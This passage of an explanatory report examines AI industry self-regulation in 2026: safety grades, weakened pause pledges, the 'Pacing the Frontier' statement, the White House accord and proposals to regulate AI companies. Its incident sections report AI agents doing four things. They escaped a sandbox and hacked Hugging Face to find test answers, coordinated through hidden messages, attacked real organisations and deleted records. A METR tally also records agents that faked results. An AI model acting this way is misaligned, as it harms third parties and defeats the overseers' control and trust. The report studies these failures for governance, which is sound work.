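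The Singapore Consensus is an agreement about what to study, and it binds no company. Many of the biologists who agreed on containment at Asilomar ran the laboratories that would have to follow the rules, and the main public funder adopted those rules the next day. By contrast, a scientist at OpenAI who endorses a research priority does not commit OpenAI to funding it, let alone to delaying a model until the research is finished. The Singapore Consensus could still help companies write a better agreement, since it shows that experts from rival countries share a view of the technical problems.

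### Grades from a critic

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and sent it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the companies from A to F in each area, deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for two areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for preventing AI from escaping human control or causing a comparable catastrophe.

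| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Wang and colleagues judged companies by the companies' own promises, whereas these experts judged them by what the experts thought safety requires. The resulting grades are useful but depend heavily on the choice of experts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the experts are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. The criteria also reward companies for answering the institute's own survey, which four of the nine did not do, and for endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the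 institute had organised. Mistral complained that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

These objections cast more doubt on the exact grades than on the ranking at the top. The index's top three companies also finished among the top six in Wang and colleagues' study, which used a narrower and more mechanical method. But both methods rely mostly on what companies choose to publish, so they favour companies that write a lot about safety.

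### Promises to pause

The index's most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold.

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because it had published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed itself to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that commitment with two lists, the first of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the second of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will not promise to follow the second list alone, but has promised to follow it when it can be confident that the relevant rivals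 are doing so too. The company also publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding", and grades its own progress towards them.

In its February post, Anthropic blamed the ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of the strictest precautions. It cited the research organisation RAND's finding that nobody can yet secure model weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors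 are blazing ahead".

OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The argument is partly right. In the earlier example of five firms, a firm that takes the precaution alone loses more than it gains, but it still protects the other four. A pause achieves less than that if a rival soon builds the same dangerous model, because it only delays the danger until the rival catches up. A lone pause therefore achieves more the further ahead the company is, and Anthropic and OpenAI are usually at or near the front.

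Observers dispute whether Anthropic broke its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Anthropic had always said that it would revise the policy, and every framework on METR's list allows for updates. It also announced the change and gave its reasons, which is better than keeping a promise on paper and ignoring it. But by its own account, it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while rivals raced on, so it gave up the commitment before it was tested. Outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company may withdraw once keeping it looks likely to hurt the company.

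Anthropic kept some demanding promises. In May 2025 it activated the stricter protections that its policy required for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. These included software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met a goal for automated red-teaming in October 2026, almost three months early, though it judged the result itself. The goal was for automated red-teaming to find at least as many serious ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical safeguards as all the outsiders in its reward scheme had found together.

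### "Pacing the Frontier"

By June 2026, companies that had given up promises to pause unilaterally were saying they might join a coordinated pause. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having that option, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Nobody had defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

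On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breaches, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" if it had to. "Automated AI development" meant AI that does AI research, which they feared could improve faster than people could understand or control it.

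The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The official page listed 1,171 names at first, and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces an early estimate that 9.8 per cent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The estimate is rough because it takes staff numbers from LinkedIn. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed. The statement therefore shows strong support among senior researchers, but not what most employees thought.

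Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said only that the world might need to slow development at some point and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios. The companies' involvement makes the statement less of an employee revolt than it might appear.

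The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed the main criticisms, including that AI companies were asking Washington to stop work they could in theory stop themselves. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement was too mild. He wrote that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others at 90 per cent or more. If engineers disagreed that way about the safety of a bridge, he argued, someone would close it at once.

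Each company could stop its own work, but none could make a Chinese rival stop or prove to everyone that the others had, so the charge that companies could stop themselves is only half right. They did not need a government to start designing tools to measure or verify a slowdown, however. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, made this point when he signed, urging the companies to begin voluntarily. Antitrust law would limit what they could agree to, but it does not stop a company from publishing how it would do the measuring or verification.

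In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws responded to the companies' request by calling on the companies themselves to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported the vice president's complaint and observed that no company seemed willing to slow down.

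In a September essay, Amodei then committed Anthropic, regardless of what its rivals did, to giving outside evaluators such as METR the sort of continuing access its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its commitments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that this would work without a law behind it. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them to. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators, and predicted that they would end up applying for jobs at Anthropic, where salaries are far higher. These are real weaknesses, though the nuclear industry's inspectors did useful work while many of them were on loan from the companies they inspected. Those inspectors, however, were backed by a regulator that could close the plant, and Anthropic's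 evaluators would not be.

### The dissent of November 2026

In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies who spoke to Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

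The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a small fraction of two large workforces. But employees have seen models and test results that the public has not, so their doubts deserve more weight than an outsider's. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and added that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The older promises have a gap here, because many of them concern what a company does before it releases a model, and an unreleased model took part in the July breaches.

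The sharpest public attack was *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the dangers, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They included safety researchers, open-source advocates and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

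Anthropic had weakened its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair, since it had published a long explanation in February. Max Tegmark signed the statement even though he chairs the institute behind the July safety index, which had ranked Anthropic first. His criticism is consistent with that ranking, because Anthropic's C+ was only the best of a poor set of grades. The signatories singled out Anthropic because, more than its rivals, it presents itself as a safety company and benefits from that reputation.

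On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. In an essay published the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) disagreed, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

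*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the delay. This suggests that a company can sometimes slow down alone without investors punishing it. But six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic alone will decide in January whether it was long enough.

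## The July 2026 AI breaches and the White House accord

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during a test, and Anthropic then discovered that its own models had done similar things. These were the first accidents serious enough to show how frontier developers respond to them. Ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, six companies signed the White House accord. They backed outside audits but accepted no penalty for breaking the agreement.

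### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had removed many of the safeguards used in its released products to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment without general internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the answers to the test.

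OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) helps to explain why the AI agents went so far. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. They were supposed to work separately, but found a way to leave each other messages and divide up the work. A few declined to take part. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

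Hugging Face stopped the attack and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an AI system had carried out the whole attack, but that the company did not know whose system it was. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. The next day its staff connected it with the attack on Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

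OpenAI acknowledged its role soon after learning of the incident, but its first announcement described the test environment as highly isolated and did not mention any earlier warnings. At a press event two days later, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident, according to Fortune (2026), and the company promised a technical report without giving a date.

The report, published on 26 August, was much less flattering. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the managers who dealt with it did not know how much the messages mattered. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and within days the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before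 the break-in. It had been running similar monitoring on much of its other work, but not on these tests.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open, so the models did not need to escape the test environment.

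The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and carried on after recognising the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site used by programmers, and 15 real systems installed it. It had noted in its written reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into one company but stopped once it realised its target was real.

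Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and pointed out that the newest model had stopped by itself. Its later assessment was much less reassuring. Anthropic's researchers reran the models from various points in the records, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behavior when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable. The research model kept attacking in most reruns, so Anthropic concluded that its original decision to stop may have been luck.

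Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they had written. The assessment also mentions that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July account left out, and discloses a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Outside testers also found problems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported 19 actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its own tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In October it published a follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which replayed the scenario. Mythos 5 attacked no less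 often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, which supports Anthropic's second explanation over its first.

### Comparing the two companies

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How the public found out | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI took responsibility five days later | Anthropic announced it; the organisations it had reached had not noticed |
| First known warning or incident | Late May, not passed on to the right people | January, not found until August |
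| Outside inquiry | Three researchers, six days on site | METR, eight weeks at first, with the option to extend |
| Pause in training | Two weeks for some models, with the largest planned run still on hold in late August | Several weeks for riskier kinds of training |

The victim spoke before OpenAI did, which looks worse for OpenAI, but Anthropic took longer to notice anything. In a letter to Dario Amodei, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026). He also complained that the company had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions, and he cited OpenAI's technical report as an example to follow. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks, but Casar replied that nobody outside the company could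 judge this without the logs. Anthropic later published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried it most.

Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had stayed silent, which is the strongest argument for quick disclosure. INPO organised the same kind of learning from others' failures for nuclear plants.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out a narrow outside inquiry at OpenAI's offices. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from the cases it points out, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the researchers' conclusions. It gives the period examined as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune gives a shorter one, 7 to 13 July, and says that OpenAI chose it. In either case, the researchers did not examine the missed warning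 in May, which reveals the most about how the company was run.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study the training data. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers disobeyed users, left test environments or faked results. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly meets the request, because it covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

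Both companies paused training and made repairs. OpenAI restricted access to the model most responsible and now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to stop the work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a system that blocks a model's attempt to leave its test environment and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with weakened safeguards to follow new rules, such as checking beforehand that the environment is sealed and that each task has a solution. Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading companies to reveal a pause in training. Both companies lost research time to these pauses, which makes the pauses better evidence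 of seriousness than an apology. But each company decided for itself when its repairs were good enough to resume.

### Official questions

Members of both parties in Congress responded within days, introducing two bills on 23 July. Buie-Moltz describes them in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports.

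Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, warned in the same article that companies might hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically brought punishment. That is a real risk, but a law can punish concealment more heavily than the accident. Every government fine that Cruise paid was for failing to report information. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker compared the problem to product recalls, where a company may know of a defect that nobody else can see. The company needs a reason to disclose the defect and a credible threat of punishment if it does not.

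The European Commission has more power over the companies than an American congressman does. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, perhaps that month. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue, however, that the law exempts research. If they are right, the Commission can regulate a model on sale but not research tests before its release, like those in which the models escaped in July.

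### From an industry alliance to a call for law

After the breach, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other technology companies announced a voluntary AI safety alliance. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that the incident should end "the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight". Branch wanted compulsory tests and regulators who could remove a dangerous system from use.

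The title overstates the evidence. Voluntary precautions had failed at two companies, but Anthropic searched its records without being legally required to, and OpenAI invited outside investigators in. Branch's narrower claim, that such efforts cannot replace oversight, is much harder to rebut, because OpenAI decided which weeks the investigators would study and nobody could overrule it.

By September OpenAI itself was calling for compulsory national safety rules for the few companies building the most capable systems. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, conceded that these companies "largely set their own rules" for the gravest risks (Lehane, 2026). He proposed shared standards for monitoring models and a duty to notify any organisation whose systems a model had broken into and seriously compromised. He also backed two California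 bills on outside assessors, SB 813 and AB 1405, and said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills it had not supported before.

But Lehane did not want to wait for Congress. He said that OpenAI would immediately work with other developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support". Three weeks later the companies reached an agreement, which the government supported.

### The text of the accord

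President Trump posted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on social media on 29 September, after lunch with technology executives. That day he also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI and Amodei for Anthropic. The chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, which was usually still called xAI, also signed. Nvidia mainly makes the chips that the others use. No Chinese developer signed.

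*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) explains the four layers. The table lists them alongside decisions that the accord leaves to the companies and the regular meetings that the White House said would follow.

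| What companies should have | What each company, or the group, still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that track dangerous abilities, check alignment and block cyberattacks | Which test result is too dangerous |
| A dedicated team to manage the controls | Whether the team can stop a test or a release |
| An outside auditor to verify that the controls work | What the auditor may see |
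| An independent committee of the board to review the auditor's reports and oversee repairs | Whether anyone outside the company reads the reports |
| Regular meetings on standards and best practice | When a standard will be ready, and whether members must follow it |

In direct response to the July breaches, the companies also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The article also says the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That test would have covered the Hugging Face breach, which nobody at OpenAI intended. But it makes the company's intentions the standard, so an auditor could approve a system that does exactly what a reckless designer wanted.

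The accord has no penalties, deadlines or enforcer. According to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". He said their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. The breaches had happened ten weeks earlier, yet OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a value of about $1.4 trillion. The companies also have no power to inspect or suspend one another, whereas a nuclear operator that ignores INPO, the industry's safety body, risks its insurance and a visit from a federal regulator.

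### Would it have prevented the breaches?

Deutscher notes that the leading companies already had several of these controls, and that OpenAI's had failed. OpenAI also had a board committee responsible for safety and security, but a warning never reached the people who could have acted on it, and the company's best monitoring did not cover the riskiest tests.

A good auditor could have caught the second problem by asking which activities the monitoring left out. It is less clear whether an auditor would have caught Anthropic's open connection, because the fault lay in tests that another company had built. The accord could therefore help a great deal if the signatories hire demanding auditors and let them examine everything, but a company can hire a lenient auditor and still say that it complies.

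### Speed against force

Supporters of the accord can fairly say it was fast. Companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, while the two bills introduced in July were still before Congress. A treaty would take even longer, and rules written into a law or treaty might be out of date by the time they applied. The accord also brings rivals together and has six powerful executives' names on a public list of precautions. Even Musk signed, although his company had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum. According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

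Amodei, who also signed, told reporters the accord was only "a start". It mentions future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. If that happens, reaching the accord quickly will have done little harm. The danger is that politicians will treat a page of voluntary commitments as a reason to delay legislation, as Goyder long ago expected self-regulation to do for companies.

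The government is also an awkward choice to enforce the accord. On the day of the signing, Trump repeated his support for building data centres rapidly, while polls showed widespread public worry about AI. According to the Straits Times, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports the president. An official enforcer without such ties would be easier to trust, although the donation itself does not prove that the terms were lenient in return.

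It is hard to tell what the accord has changed since it was signed. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and the companies' representatives were to meet regularly. But the most visible safety work of the autumn did not come from the accord. In October Anthropic, like the institute, published an assessment of the British tests, as it had promised in August. A month before the signing, Anthropic had also announced its plan for METR to investigate the July incidents, and Amodei presented the six-week delay of its next model as the company's own decision. Because the accord set no deadline for the first audits, outsiders have no date to hold signatories to, and a signatory that has done nothing yet can say that it is still preparing.

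### What METR could and could not confirm

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, shows what an outside check can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. In February it had called the risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

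METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR agreed with Anthropic, but with significant caveats. If the models are safe because their capabilities are limited, the conclusion becomes less reliable with each more capable model, and Anthropic reportedly had much stronger models in house by late November. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have learned this from published documents, but METR could tell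 the public without publishing the examples.

But the reviewers could not show that the models were safe, because nobody has a test that would prove it, and they could not make Anthropic change anything. They also reviewed only one section of the report. In another section, according to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered its contractors' chats. The company had announced those filters in May 2025 as one of its stricter protections. An outside reviewer's approval covers only the questions the reviewer was asked, and a company that publishes the approval has every reason to let people think it covers more.

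### Restraint over code-breaking

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, messages and state secrets private. The companies had told the American government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

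A few days earlier, The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks and protects codes for the United States, wanted both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

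This is real restraint by two fierce competitors, since a company gains prestige by publishing a famous result first. But they gave up fairly little, because neither promised to stop looking for weaknesses and the findings would be dangerous to publish in any case. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued against slowing the research at all, because other countries and companies will make the same discoveries. She called for careful disclosure instead (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

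The episode suggests that rivals can agree quickly on a narrow and obvious danger, especially when a government agency is pressing them. But the public has to take the companies' word that there is no immediate threat, and publishing the evidence could do harm. An independent cryptographer with access to the findings could confirm the companies' claim without disclosing the evidence, much as METR did with Anthropic's withheld examples.

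### Giving agreement the force of law

Several proposals would keep the industry's expertise and add compulsion. Mark Thomas, a law student at Harvard, published the most detailed one, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), in April, before the breaches. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that makes rules for American stockbrokers. More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA, and they must belong to trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them.

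Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a similar agency for AI and require every company above a certain size to join a single industry body, probably the Frontier Model Forum. Each member would have a seat on the body's board, alongside independent directors the agency approved. Small changes to the rules, such as a new test, could take effect at once, and the agency could reverse them later. Larger changes would need public comment and approval within months. If a model scored too high on a test for biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. A company that released the model anyway could face a fine or have the model suspended, and in extreme cases the body could put the company out of business.

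The plan addresses two problems that the accord does not. American rivals would have to take the same precautions, so a careful company would no longer fall behind them by taking those precautions. Congress would also have authorised the companies to set standards together, which would make an antitrust case much harder to bring. The accord's regular meetings have no such protection, and eleven days before the signing, subscribers had sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

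Thomas admits that such bodies have weaknesses, and that FINRA failed to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud, but expects that a fraudster would find it harder to hide among a dozen AI companies than among thousands of brokers. That is probably right, but a small membership would also make severe penalties harder to use. FINRA can ban a broker without most investors noticing, whereas a body with a dozen members would hesitate to shut down OpenAI because so many people and businesses depend on it. It would therefore need smaller penalties that it was willing to use. The plan also does not address competition from China.

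Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, prefers competition between several private assessors to one industry body. The government would license and supervise the assessors. A developer could choose to submit to one, and if it met the assessor's standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for damages. The assessor would look at the whole company, including models used only inside it, and so could have examined the kind of tests that went wrong in July.

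Ball's reward for developers is sensibly limited to protection from lawsuits over what their customers do, so OpenAI would still have been liable for what its own models did to Hugging Face. But companies could choose not to join, and those with the worst controls have the most reason to stay out. Assessors that depend on developers for business might also be tempted to go easy on them. Ball includes safeguards against this, but their effect would depend largely on how readily the government withdrew an assessor's licence.

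California's SB 813 is close to Ball's idea. In the version Thomas described, a state commission would license independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety, and companies that took part would get some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that a voluntary scheme cannot stop companies from undercutting each other. OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, after it had passed the legislature. It also endorsed AB 1405, which would set rules for the independence and openness of AI auditors. Such rules would fill one of the accord's largest gaps by defining who counts as an independent auditor.

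*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House was already reviewing a proposal for a body like FINRA in July. It also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested something similar, with membership voluntary at first and compulsory once the safety tests had proved reliable. The accord could serve as the voluntary stage of such a plan. But if the companies themselves decided when the tests were reliable enough, the compulsory stage might never come.

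## Polls and votes on AI

By the time six companies signed the White House accord, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and few trusted either its makers or the government to handle it. Americans were also using AI more than ever. In 2026 dozens of American towns voted on the data centres that run AI, and nearly all chose restrictions, but nobody has held a vote on AI itself.

### Worry jumped in 2023

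Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the answers up to late June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

| Year | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 65 and over | More excited, all adults |
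|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 45% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 61% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 59% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 56% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 59% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise from 37 to 52 per cent happened between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2026) puts the latest survey's margin of error at 1.8 percentage points, so the small changes since 2023 mean little. Only the youngest adults have kept growing more worried.

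Other pollsters ask about harm and find a more recent decline in opinion of AI. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March in which 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent in a year. But that share had been 40 per cent in 2023, so opinion had improved and then fallen back nearly to its 2023 level.

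Jobs are a large part of the worry. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) found that 53 per cent feared AI could put them or someone they lived with out of work.

### The technology, its makers and its regulators

A person can trust a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet without trusting the company that made it, so a poll's results may depend on which of the two it asks about. In February, YouGov (2026) asked about the technology and found that 58 per cent of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, while 35 per cent trusted it at least a fair amount.

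*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults. It found that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons say they are not fans of the big AI firms.

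Americans trust the government even less. In the same Pew survey, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Distrust fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans but rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. Over the same period, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, so many people were probably judging the party in office more than the government's skill as a regulator. Even so, a new president may not be enough to restore confidence. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre in Chicago. In that poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

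Yet when the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who distrust the government to regulate AI may still want it to do the job rather than AI companies.

The most direct evidence on self-regulation comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, nine days before the companies signed the accord. Lange (2026) reports in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that 73 per cent of the 1,277 respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Many doubted that the companies could regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Fifty-five per cent thought a slowdown in AI development would be good, 13 per cent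 thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

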